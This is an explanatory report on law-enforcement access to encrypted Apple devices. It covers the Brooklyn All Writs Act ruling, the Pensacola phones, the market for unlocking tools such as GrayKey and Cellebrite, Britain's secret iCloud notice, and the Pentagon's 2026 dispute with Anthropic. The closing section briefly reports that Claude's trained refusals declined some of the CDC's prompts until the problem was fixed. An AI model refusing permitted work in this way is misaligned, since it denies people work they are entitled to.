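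Orenstein, the magistrate judge, would not sign the order without hearing from Apple. Apple at first addressed only the practical burden, as he had asked. When he invited it to comment on the law, it argued that the All Writs Act gave him no power to issue the order. Feng pleaded guilty three days after the oral argument, but the government still wanted the order because Feng had yet to be sentenced and it was still looking for his customers and suppliers. By February 2016, Apple and the government were fighting over similar orders in about a dozen cases.

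This case was easier for the government than San Bernardino in one respect, because Apple did not need to write new software. But Orenstein ruled against the government on 29 February. His 50-page ruling held that the Act did not authorise the order, and that he would have refused it even if it had.

Orenstein's main argument concerned the wording of the Act, which lets courts issue orders that are necessary or appropriate in aid of their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". He accepted that the order would help to carry out a valid warrant, but disagreed with the government about the quoted phrase. The government took it to allow any order that Congress had not prohibited, expressly or by implication. Orenstein thought this reading made the words "usages and principles" redundant, since "agreeable to the law" would have meant the same.

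Orenstein tested the government's reading with an imaginary case in which the president asked Congress for a law authorising such orders and every member voted against it. The government's reading would have let a court issue them anyway, because Congress had refused permission without enacting a ban. Orenstein found this absurd. He also doubted that it was constitutional, because courts would be giving the executive powers that the legislature had considered and withheld. He noted that on the day the government applied for the order, Comey had told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation.

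This argument is weak because a judge cannot easily tell what Congress has rejected. The government said a failure to legislate can mean many things. Orenstein agreed that inaction alone proves little, but thought that years of hearings and proposals showed a deliberate choice. Yet the proposals he listed included three bills from 2015 that would have stopped the government from demanding this kind of help, and Congress had not passed those either. Another judge could have concluded that Congress had not made up its mind. Orenstein himself called it a "close call" whether existing laws already ruled out such orders by implication.

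Orenstein then applied the three factors from the 1977 case. He found Apple too remote from the crime, because Feng owned the phone and Apple had done nothing to help him. The government had relied on the software licence, which forbade Feng to sell or redistribute iOS, but Orenstein rejected this argument because Feng had sold methamphetamine, not iOS. He also considered Apple to be declining to help with the search rather than obstructing it, whereas the telephone company in the 1977 case had kept agents away from equipment they could have used themselves.

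When Orenstein weighed the burden on Apple, he considered the growing number of requests as well as the cost of unlocking one phone. He also counted Apple's choice to put its customers' privacy first, which he thought a company was entitled to make. At the hearing, he had asked whether the government could use the Act to force a drug company with moral objections to supply drugs for executions. The government eventually answered that this would depend on the facts and the law at the time. Orenstein took this as a sign that the government's theory had no clear limit.

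His discussion of necessity is the part most relevant to San Bernardino. In July 2015, in the prosecution of Adamou Djibo, government lawyers in the same district had told another judge that Homeland Security investigators could override an iPhone's passcode. They were relying on the IP-Box, a device that tries one passcode after another. Three months later, they told Orenstein that agents could not examine Feng's phone without Apple. When he asked about the contradiction, they said the method depended on the phone and might trigger auto-erase on Feng's.

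This explanation was technically plausible. An expert had testified in the Djibo case that the device was "finicky", and Djibo had a different model of iPhone with a later version of iOS. But Orenstein held that the government had to prove it needed Apple's help, and that its statements were unreliable because they conflicted. It had therefore not shown that no private supplier other than Apple could help. He also criticised the government for claiming it could not unlock the phone itself while refusing to disclose what its intelligence agencies could do.

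Orenstein wrote this 16 days before the FBI's vendor came back with its solution. He was less accurate in a footnote, where he suggested that the San Bernardino case might be impossible to conclude without a ruling on the Act, because the attackers were dead and no guilty plea could end it early. He had not considered that an outside supplier could end the case.

The government appealed to Margo Brodie, a district judge in Brooklyn, on 7 March. It continued the appeal after the San Bernardino unlock, telling her in a letter of 8 April that it did not intend to change its application (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016). This was consistent with Comey's statement that the vendor's tool did not work on the iPhone 5s.

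On the evening of 21 April, someone gave the government the passcode, and agents entered it that night. The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) told Brodie in a letter the next day, describing the person only as "an individual". Motherboard reported that Feng had apparently remembered the code after earlier saying he had forgotten it. Brodie denied the government's application as moot on 25 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*.

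The Brooklyn appeal ended much as the California case did, though the government got access free from an individual instead of paying a vendor. Other judges can consult Orenstein's opinion but do not have to follow it, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning.

### Who gained

The FBI got the data it had asked for, which turned out to be of little use. But it gave up a test case whose facts were about as sympathetic as it could hope for, and it lost credibility. The Justice Department's inspector general noted in *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the Accuracy of FBI Statements*, a summary published with the report, that the government had to withdraw its claim to need the manufacturer in this case "and by implication in other cases". The next judge to hear such a claim would have good reason to ask which vendors the FBI had tried.

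Apple never wrote GovtOS, and no court established that it could be forced to. In a statement quoted by Courthouse News Service, the company said that the case "should never have been brought". But Apple also did not get a ruling that would have protected it from the next request, and although it could refuse to build the tool, it could not stop the FBI from unlocking the phone another way.

Apple also did not learn how the vendor got in, because the FBI decided not to tell it about the flaw. Boutrous had told Pym that if the government returned after its tests, Apple would want to respond, and the new method would be part of the evidentiary hearing. The government's withdrawal made the flaw easier to keep secret because, without a hearing, Apple's lawyers could not question the FBI about the method under oath.

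This left Apple knowing less than it would have if it had obeyed the order and written the software itself. Instead, the FBI and a vendor with other government customers had a tool that Apple knew nothing about. The tool probably did little harm to iPhone users, given its narrow reach and short life. Still, Cook had warned about the danger of such a tool existing, and Apple's successful refusal did not prevent that.

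On balance, Apple did better out of the legal dispute than the FBI. Apple avoided writing the software and setting a precedent, as it had wanted. The FBI got into the phone, which it had said was its only aim, but some of its officials had also wanted a ruling.

### The suit over the vendor's name and price

The dispute with Apple took place largely in public, through briefs and sworn declarations that anyone could read, but the deal that replaced Apple's help was secret. The Associated Press, Vice Media and Gannett, which publishes USA Today, asked the FBI for its records of the purchase under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued in September 2016. Their *Complaint* (2016) argued that the public could not oversee the FBI's spending without knowing what it had paid and whom it had dealt with.

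During the suit, the FBI released 100 of 123 pages in redacted form, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*. The redactions removed the vendor's name and the price. Judge Tanya Chutkan ruled for the FBI on both points on 30 September 2017. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), she accepted that naming the vendor could expose a law enforcement technique and help people get around it. She also accepted that disclosing the price could harm national security, because it might reveal how highly the FBI valued access to suspects' phones and how much the tool could do.

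The argument for withholding the firm's name is stronger than the argument for withholding the price. Someone who knows which firm built a tool can study that firm's researchers and past work for clues to the flaw the tool used. They could learn much less from a single price, and Feinstein had already publicly given a figure four months before the ruling.

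## The Pensacola iPhones and the trade in unlocking tools

The FBI's next public clash with Apple began less than four years after the San Bernardino unlock, and it also ended with the FBI unlocking the phones without Apple's help. On 6 December 2019, Mohammed Saeed Alshamrani, a second lieutenant in the Royal Saudi Air Force, killed three US sailors and severely wounded eight other Americans at Naval Air Station Pensacola in Florida. Law enforcement officers killed him during the attack. He had two iPhones, and he broke off from the gunfight to shoot one of them.

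### Barr's demand and Apple's answer

Within a day, the FBI had a court's permission to search both phones. Its laboratory got them working again, but the FBI did not have the passcodes. The bureau tried its "readily available options" and then approached Apple in early January 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice release *Attorney General William P. Barr and FBI Director Christopher Wray Announce Significant Developments*.

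Attorney General Barr made the request public on 13 January. He said in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces the Findings of the Criminal Investigation* that Apple had so far given no "substantive assistance" and called on technology companies to help find a solution.

Apple rejected Barr's claim. In a statement reproduced in 9to5Mac's *AG Barr says Apple has provided no ‘substantive assistance’*, it said it had answered every request promptly, often within hours, and had handed over many gigabytes of information. Pfefferkorn, in *The FBI is mad because it keeps getting into locked iPhones*, says this included iCloud backups, account information and transaction records for several accounts. Apple had given the FBI the data it held, as it had in 2016, but Barr wanted help opening the phones themselves.

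This time the government did not take Apple to court. It may have expected awkward questions there, because Orenstein had ruled against it in Brooklyn and the inspector general had since criticised the FBI for not asking its vendors.

The phones were also old. Pfefferkorn identifies them as an iPhone 5 and an iPhone 7. The iPhone 5 has the same processor as Farook's 5c and, like the 5c, no Secure Enclave. 9to5Mac argued that outside companies could easily open both models. It added in February that the FBI had already unlocked an iPhone 11, a much newer model, in two other cases, which made the bureau look as if it was delaying to put pressure on Apple. The FBI's later account contradicts this suspicion, though it was reasonable after the San Bernardino episode.

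### What the FBI found, and how long it took

On 18 May 2020, Barr and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, announced that the bureau had opened both phones after more than four months. Wray said that the FBI had asked every partner and company that might have a solution, and that none did. "So we did it ourselves", he said, according to Fox Business' *FBI blasts Apple in Pensacola attack probe*.

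Officials did not explain why the vendors had failed on such old phones. The damage may have been the reason. A long passcode is another possibility, because a tool that gets past auto-erase and the waits still has to guess. At 80 milliseconds a guess, a ten-digit code could take

10,000,000,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 million seconds,

or about 25 years. Barr, in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Updates to the Findings*, admitted that the FBI had needed luck as well as ingenuity, which would fit either explanation.

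Unlike Farook's phone, these two held a lot of evidence. The Justice Department said they showed Alshamrani had been radicalised by 2015 and had joined the Saudi air force to carry out a "special operation". He had discussed plans and tactics with members of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula and conferred with them until the night before the attack. Barr said information from the phones also helped a counterterrorism operation in Yemen against one of these contacts, Abdullah al-Maliki.

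Al-Qaeda had already claimed the shooting, so the phones mainly supplied proof and detail. Strohm (2020), in *FBI*, noted that the officials stopped short of saying the group had directed it. The officials were also arguing for new legislation, which gave them a reason to stress the phones' value. Still, unlike the officials who described Farook's phone, they made specific claims on the record.

The announcement renewed the dispute between Apple and the FBI. Wray said Apple had given "effectively no help" and that the delay could have let conspirators destroy evidence. Apple called the FBI's claims false and "an excuse to weaken encryption", according to Bloomberg News' *Apple Pushes Back Against ‘False Claims’ After FBI Criticism* (2020). Brett Max Kaufman of the American Civil Liberties Union told Strohm that the Justice Department loudly demands backdoors after every attack and then quietly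 finds another way in.

Kaufman was right that the government had now twice said it needed Apple and then managed without it. But Barr made a good point when he replied that the FBI's success was "not a scalable solution". The work had cost large sums, and he expected the odds of success to fall every year as encryption improved. It had also taken the FBI's best technicians four months, so the method was no use to a local detective with a stolen-goods case. Wray said the technique was "of pretty limited application" and would not fix the FBI's wider problem with Apple.

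### From one exploit to a price list

The detective could, however, buy an unlocking tool. Two of the main suppliers were Grayshift, an American firm that makes an iPhone-unlocking device called GrayKey, and Cellebrite, the Israeli company that many people had wrongly credited with the San Bernardino unlock. *Mass Extraction* (Koepke, Weil and colleagues, 2020) lists their prices, drawn partly from police purchase records. The report was written for Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that opposes any police use of these tools.

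| Product | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cellebrite UFED | about $10,000, plus $3,000 to $4,000 a year | the basic tool for copying and searching phones |
| GrayKey | $15,000 to $30,000 | a device for getting into iPhones |
| Cellebrite Advanced Services | $1,950 per phone, less in bulk | Cellebrite unlocks a phone that police send in |
| Cellebrite Premium | $75,000 to $150,000 | the advanced unlocking tools for use in-house |

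At $1,950 a phone, the $900,000 that the FBI reportedly paid in 2016 would have paid for unlocking about 460 phones. The price probably fell so far because a vendor with hundreds of customers can spread the cost of an exploit among them.

Like Condor, GrayKey gets past the limits on guessing and then tries passcodes in turn. By 2018, the default iPhone passcode had six digits instead of four. That April, the cryptographer Matthew Green estimated that guessing a six-digit code would take at most 22 hours, and an eight-digit code at most 92 days.

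Actual cases could take longer. In August 2018, Seattle police sent Cellebrite an iPhone X with an unknown six-digit code. Cellebrite received it on 24 August, started work on 28 August and finished 15 days later, on 12 September. That is far longer than 22 hours, so either guessing was much slower on that model or something else took up most of the time.

The tools can also recover some data without the passcode. A phone has to receive calls and sound alarms after a restart, before its owner unlocks it, so it leaves a small part of its data readable. Once the owner has entered the passcode, the phone keeps many of its encryption keys in memory even after the screen locks again, so a tool may recover much more. Grayshift also offered HideUI, a program that police install on a phone to record the passcode the next time someone enters it.

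Even so, police could not open every phone. Koepke and colleagues cite an investigator who used GrayKey and Cellebrite's basic tool to get data from 25 of the 33 phones in his cases. For the other eight, he would have needed to pay for the advanced service or wait for a new exploit.

### How many agencies had the tools

Upturn found that at least 2,000 law enforcement agencies across all 50 US states and the District of Columbia had bought phone-extraction tools. Its researchers started in February 2019 by sending more than 110 public records requests to police departments, sheriffs, prosecutors and crime laboratories, and received over 12,000 pages of documents. They then looked for more buyers in press reports, state and city spending databases, federal grant records and GovSpend, a commercial database of government purchases.

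The extra sources mattered because many agencies did not cooperate. Cincinnati police refused the request, but public spending data showed that they had paid more than $100,000 to vendors including Cellebrite and Grayshift. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville asked for more than $700,000 in fees to answer the request.

The 2,000 agencies that bought the tools were about 11 percent of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States, but they included all 50 of the largest police departments. The tools also reached departments that had not bought them, because small departments often ask larger ones to extract data for them, and the FBI let local police use its laboratories and at least 84 self-service kiosks.

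In another way, the count makes police look more capable than they were, because it covers any purchase of a phone-extraction product, and many of these products are most useful on phones that are already unlocked. In 2017, 28 percent of smartphone users had no screen lock. Owners also often agree to a search. In Harris County, Texas, 53 percent of 1,583 extractions involved consent or a phone whose owner had died or abandoned it. The figure of 2,000 therefore counts agencies that could copy a phone's contents. The number that could break into a locked, recent iPhone was certainly smaller, and nobody has published it.

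The same caution applies to the 50,000 extractions that Koepke and colleagues found in just 44 agencies' records from 2015 to 2019. They do show how ordinary phone searches had become. Police searched phones in murder cases, but also over shoplifting, graffiti and a $70 debt at a McDonald's.

Upturn's records suggest that more than a few local agencies could pay for the cheaper tools for getting around encryption. Shaker Heights, an Ohio city of fewer than 50,000 people, had spent at least $136,134. The Manhattan district attorney's office had argued that it was one of the few local agencies able to pay for such tools. That argument is stronger for Cellebrite Premium, which could cost more than many small departments spent on phone tools in several years.

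### Apple's countermeasures

Apple could make a flaw harder to exploit without knowing which one a vendor was using. Azimuth had entered Farook's phone through the charging port, and GrayKey and Cellebrite's tools also connect through that port. In July 2018, Apple released a version of iOS that stops the port from carrying data once a phone has been locked for an hour. The phone still charges, but a tool plugged into it has much less software to attack.

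Motherboard reported in June 2018, before the final release, that Grayshift had told customers it had already beaten the feature in a test version. Apple later tightened the protection, and attackers kept working on it. In February 2025, Apple fixed a flaw that let someone holding a locked phone switch the protection off. Apple said the flaw might have been used in an extremely sophisticated attack on specific people.

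In late 2024, Apple added an automatic restart to the iPhone. If nobody unlocks the phone for about three days, it restarts and loses the encryption keys held in memory. Police could previously keep a seized phone charged until a vendor found a new exploit that could extract much of its data. Now they have about three days before they need the passcode for most of it.

Apple has also changed the hardware. In 2019, independent researchers published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in a part of the iPhone's chips that no software update can change. Vendors could rely on it permanently for older phones, but models from late 2018 onwards do not have the flaw and allow far fewer passcode guesses in a given time.

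Vendors have kept up unevenly. Cellebrite announced support for iOS 13 less than three weeks after its release in September 2019, although "support" can mean copying data from a phone that someone has already unlocked. A year later, Cellebrite's information sheet for its advanced service listed full extraction from every iPhone from the 4S to the 11, but only for versions of iOS up to 13.4.1. Apple had released the next version in May 2020, so phones that were updated promptly had been running versions outside Cellebrite's published claims for months.

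Leaked vendor documents from 2024 show a similar gap. In April, Cellebrite had no working method for locked iPhones on iOS 17.4, released the month before. In November, GrayKey could get only partial data from most recent iPhones on the first release of iOS 18.

Police therefore pay for access more like a subscription than a one-time purchase. A department with a GrayKey pays in the hope that Grayshift will find a new vulnerability each time Apple fixes one, and a phone held as evidence stays locked until it does. Apple cannot keep police out of iPhones altogether by refusing to help, but its security fixes strongly affect which phones police can open and when.

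### Two recent tests

A Secret Service sniper killed Thomas Matthew Crooks after he shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024. The FBI announced two days later that it had got into Crooks's phone. People familiar with the investigation told reporters that agents in Pittsburgh had first tried the Cellebrite software they already had, but it failed. The FBI then sent the phone to its laboratory at Quantico, Virginia. Cellebrite supplied unreleased software, which opened the phone within 40 minutes.

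This was the market at its best for the government. The FBI needed two days to unlock the phone, compared with nearly four months for Farook's, and had no reason to ask the manufacturer for help. But few customers could expect the same service. A vendor will send unreleased software to the FBI after an attempt on a presidential candidate's life, but probably not to a county sheriff. Crooks's phone was also a Samsung, and Cellebrite's own list from that April suggests that the FBI would have waited longer for a fully updated iPhone.

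The second test had the opposite result. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter. They were investigating a government contractor, Aurelio Perez-Lugones, whom they suspected of giving her classified information. They took a phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a recording device and an exercise watch, according to the 24 February *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

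Natanson's iPhone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Apple introduced in 2022 for people who might face sophisticated attacks. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The FBI tried to break into a reporter’s phone* explains that the mode turns off features attackers often exploit, such as certain web technologies and link previews in messages. It also blocks connections to accessories and computers unless the phone is unlocked, without the one-hour grace period that the ordinary setting allows.

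On 30 January, the government told the court that the FBI's forensic team "could not extract that device" because of Lockdown Mode, in a passage that 9to5Mac quotes. 404 Media's *FBI Couldn’t Get into WaPo Reporter’s iPhone Because It Had Lockdown Mode* drew attention to the filing and added the caution "at least for now".

That caution is sensible. The filing is good evidence that the FBI's usual tools failed, but the FBI may have had only a week to use them. On 21 January, the court ordered the government to preserve the devices and not review anything on them, which probably discouraged further attempts. The FBI had needed more than four months to unlock the Pensacola phones. The filing also doesn't show how much Lockdown Mode added to the iPhone's other protections, because the FBI had no identical phone with the setting off to compare.

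The FBI did get into one of the laptops with Natanson's fingerprint. She used the encrypted messaging app Signal on both her phone and her computer, so the laptop may have held some of the conversations the FBI could not reach on the phone. Investigators who cannot buy a way into one device can often find the same data elsewhere, as they did with the iCloud backups in San Bernardino and Pensacola.

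Vendors keep their current capabilities secret, so nobody outside the trade can say exactly which phones they can open in late 2026. The public evidence suggests that police can get into many older or unpatched phones within days, while a recent, updated iPhone can stay locked for months. Natanson's case suggests that Lockdown Mode makes an iPhone even harder for the FBI to get into. A new exploit could suddenly change this, and the public might not hear of it for years.

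The government also faced a legal obstacle. Magistrate Judge William Porter had approved a warrant only for records connected with Perez-Lugones, but the devices also held the work of a reporter with nearly 1,200 confidential sources. Porter later found that prosecutors had failed to mention the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that restricts searches of journalists' materials. On 24 February, he ruled that the court would search the devices itself and return whatever fell outside the warrant (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026).

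On 4 May, a district judge upheld Porter's decision in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). Porter had not yet begun the review. If the iPhone was still locked, the court could not read it either, so the ruling mattered mainly for the other devices.

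## Britain's order for encrypted iCloud data

In February 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide the ability to read the encrypted data that its customers keep in iCloud. This access would be much broader than what police get from the tools they buy for locked phones, which work only on the phone itself, and no outside supplier could readily sell it to Britain. The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026, whereas the San Bernardino case lasted six weeks.

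### Where the keys are

Apple encrypts its customers' iCloud data, but under the standard setting it also keeps the keys to most of that data. It can therefore decrypt a customer's backup when a court orders it to, which is how the FBI got the backups of Farook's phone.

Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting that moves most of these keys to the customer's devices. The files stay on Apple's servers, but only devices the customer has approved can decrypt them. This is called end-to-end encryption. Apple can't read the files or give police a readable copy. It also can't restore a customer's lost access, so customers must set up a recovery key or recovery contact before turning ADP on.

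MacRumors' *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025) lists ten kinds of data that ADP covers, including photos, notes and voice memos. Of these, the device backup is probably the most useful to investigators, because it can hold much of what is on the phone, including messages. Apple still holds the keys to email, contacts and calendars, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). It end-to-end encrypts 15 other kinds of data, such as saved passwords and health records, for every customer by default.

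If police want the backup of someone who uses ADP, a copy of the files from Apple's servers is no help, because the key is far too long to guess. They need one of that person's devices and a way to unlock it. An exploit like Azimuth's can provide this, but only for one phone at a time. At the $1,950 a phone that Cellebrite charged some American police departments, 10,000 phones would cost

10,000 × $1,950 = $19.5 million.

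Police would also have to seize all 10,000 phones, which would alert their owners. They could avoid this by hacking the phones remotely, but they would have to attack each one separately, and each attack would give Apple another chance to discover the flaw. If Apple held the keys, police with a warrant could get any customer's backup without touching a device or alerting the customer.

### The notice and Apple's withdrawal of ADP

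Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing and domestic security, can give a communications company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice obliges the company to be able to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The company may have to be able to remove encryption that it has applied. It can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases. The company must not reveal that the notice exists unless the Home Secretary agrees.

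The Washington Post broke the story on 7 February 2025. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) summarises its article, which said that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January requiring a "blanket capability" to view fully encrypted material. The Post expected Apple to stop offering encrypted storage in Britain, but said this would not satisfy the demand for access in other countries.

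Apple did so two weeks later. From 21 February, customers in Britain could no longer turn ADP on. Apple could not turn it off for existing users, so it said it would give them time to turn it off themselves, which they would have to do to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple had still not set a deadline in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*.

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) concludes that Apple "effectively complied" by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP). That is fair for new British customers, because Apple holds their keys and can answer a warrant. But the withdrawal did not give the government access to the data of people in Britain who already used ADP, or of anyone abroad. Apple had no similar compromise available in 2016, when the phone was already locked and the court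 had ordered the company to write new software.

Apple also challenged the notice at the tribunal, and the government tried to keep the case itself secret. On 5 March it asked the judges not to list the hearing publicly, even without names. Singh and Johnson refused, saying that a hearing nobody knew about would be "a truly extraordinary step". On 7 April they also refused to keep Apple's name and the subject of the claim secret, but they neither confirmed nor denied the press reports.

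In July the tribunal told the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge* by the campaign group Privacy International. The judges could then have heard legal arguments in public about what would follow if Apple had received a notice, without anyone admitting that it had. Privacy International was bringing its own claim with Liberty, another campaign group, and two individuals.

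### American pressure and the second notice

The most effective opposition came from the US government, which had itself demanded Apple's help in 2016 and 2020. On 25 February 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that she shared their "grave concern" about access to Americans' data. President Trump told the Spectator that his administration had said to Britain "you can't do this", and he compared the British move to something people hear about China doing.

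The administration mainly objected to Britain reaching Americans' data. In a televised exchange about free speech, Vice President Vance said that what the British did in their own country was up to them. According to *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (Martin, 2026), the reported demand also appeared to contradict a US–UK agreement that bars each country from intentionally targeting the other's citizens. This is arguable, because a notice creates the ability to access data but does not target anyone. Still, Americans had reason to worry about how Britain would use that ability.

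On 20 July, the Financial Times quoted a British official as saying the Home Office would "have to back down". On 19 August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' encrypted data. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. It covered only British users, and two senior British figures said Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. Liberty (2026) dates the dismissal of Apple's first claim to the same month, and the tribunal later attributed the dismissal to a change of circumstances.

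The second notice more likely dates from September than July, because the Financial Times reported it at the time. The July date appears in the Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters story. Reuters may have confused the notice with Apple's second claim, filed in July 2026. That claim contests the new, British-only order, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. Nobody has publicly explained why Apple waited about ten months to file it, though Apple may have asked for a review first.

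### What the tribunal confirmed

The government kept refusing to say whether any notice existed. Its policy is to "neither confirm nor deny", because if it denied only the false reports, its silence would confirm the true ones. At a hearing on 17 September 2026, it argued that confirming this notice would damage national security.

The tribunal's three judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) rejected the government's case for secrecy on 19 November and confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. Judges normally defer to ministers on national security, but the government had undermined its own argument. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judges' finding that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. The Home Office said its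 leak inquiries had found no source, but gave no details of them. The government had also let Apple brief senior US officials.

Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the government also produced no assessment showing that the first ruling's disclosures, in April 2025, had damaged national security. Keenan and Basri say no court had previously confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes.

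Officially, the public knows that a notice exists and that Apple is challenging it. After the ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police and intelligence agencies. The tribunal has not published the notice's text.

The January 2025 date, the worldwide reach of the first notice and the narrower scope of the second all come from press reports. These reports are probably right in outline, because several newspapers had government sources, Gabbard announced the British retreat under her own name, and the dismissal of Apple's first claim is consistent with them. They are less reliable about exactly what Apple must be able to do, since few people can have read the notices.

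The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Both sides expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and the judges will decide later how much of the notice can be made public.

### The arguments for and against the notice

The government compares a notice to ordinary search powers. Its spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that "the online world is no different". The government also says that it never has direct access to a company's systems, and that elected governments and independent judges, not company boards, should make decisions about public safety.

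In the debate over encryption, police stress child sexual abuse. Apple cannot read files protected by Advanced Data Protection (ADP), so any search of them for abuse images would have to take place on the customer's device before encryption. Apple announced a system to do this in 2021 but dropped it the next year after criticism.

Martin recounts that in 2018 two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, compared lawful access through a company with hacking a target's device. They warned that hacking conflicts with demands that governments disclose every flaw they find. The San Bernardino case supports their warning, because the FBI's purchase left Apple unaware of a flaw in its own phones. If Apple provides the access itself, the government has less reason to keep flaws secret.

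Apple replies that it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will, and that the growing number of data breaches makes strong encryption more necessary. Keys that Apple doesn't hold cannot be stolen from Apple or misused by its staff. Apple's second claim has five grounds. Two raise legal questions that the tribunal can decide entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom, and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires.

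The government's word "maintain" is accurate for customers on standard protection, whose data Apple can already decrypt, but misleading for customers with ADP, because Apple cannot read their backups and would have to get the keys back. The comparison with a house search is also imperfect, because a search warrant affects one house, whereas the notice limits the kind of storage Apple can offer everyone in Britain, including people no judge has reason to investigate.

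But Apple's warning about stolen keys also applies to its own default setting. Apple holds the backup keys of every customer who has not turned on ADP, in Britain and elsewhere, and evidently considers that risk acceptable. Most of the harm from withdrawing ADP therefore falls on people who would have chosen it, some of whom, such as journalists with confidential sources, have good reason to.

### Whether the lack of a supplier explains the pressure

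The British dispute seems to support the rule that a state puts more legal pressure on a company when it cannot buy another means of access. The US government dropped the San Bernardino case about a week after seeing the vendor's method work, but continued its Brooklyn appeal over a phone that the vendor's tool could not open. Britain had no comparable supplier, and it issued a second notice within weeks of its reported retreat in August 2025.

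The Pensacola case is evidence against the rule, because the government never took Apple to court even though the FBI's vendors could not get into the phones.

The laws also differed. Under the All Writs Act, American prosecutors had to show that they needed Apple's help, whereas British law expressly lets ministers dictate what the company itself must be able to do. A notice could therefore still serve a purpose even if a vendor could open phones. Britain was already a customer for Azimuth's exploits, according to Vice, and it still issued the notice.

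That could mean that exploits were a poor substitute for access through Apple, as the rule predicts, or that Britain uses this legal power whenever it has one, even when it can buy other tools. The scale of the request makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. A lasting ability to read any customer's backup is worth far more to a government than the contents of one phone, so the government would probably fight harder for it in either case. Such access is also too broad for any vendor to sell.

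Secrecy also distorts the comparison between the two countries. The public learned of this notice only through a leak. Other companies may have received notices and quietly obeyed, including in cases where the government could have bought what it wanted. The American record is fairly open because the disputes there became public through court filings and officials' statements.

On this evidence, the rule is plausible for the United States, where the need for a company's help is part of the legal test, but the British case adds little support. The two cases differ most clearly in the consequences of Apple's refusal. In 2016 Apple kept its product unchanged, whereas in Britain it withdrew its Advanced Data Protection (ADP) security feature and still faced a second notice. American pressure reportedly narrowed the British demand, but it did not bring ADP back to Britain.

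The 2027 hearing could produce better evidence. Apple claims that the notice goes further than necessary, which raises the question of whether the government could hack individual suspects' devices instead. As in 2016, Apple would benefit from showing that the government has another way to get the data. The tribunal may well hear that evidence in private.

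## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

Unlike Britain, which could get what it wanted only from Apple, the Pentagon had several suppliers to choose from when it disagreed with Anthropic in early 2026 over two usage restrictions on Claude. Usage restrictions are contract terms in which an AI developer forbids certain uses of its model. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

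The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other companies' models in a little over six months, as any dissatisfied customer might. But it also formally declared Anthropic a national security risk, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether the declaration was legal.

### What Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the relationship.

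The two restrictions were in force throughout, but other terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026, the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

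A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. It applies regardless of the contract's terms and works without anyone monitoring use. Trained refusals caused trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

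In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause that let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

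### The case for each side

Anthropic thought a promise to obey the law gave too little protection against mass surveillance, because existing laws dated from before AI changed what surveillance could do. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

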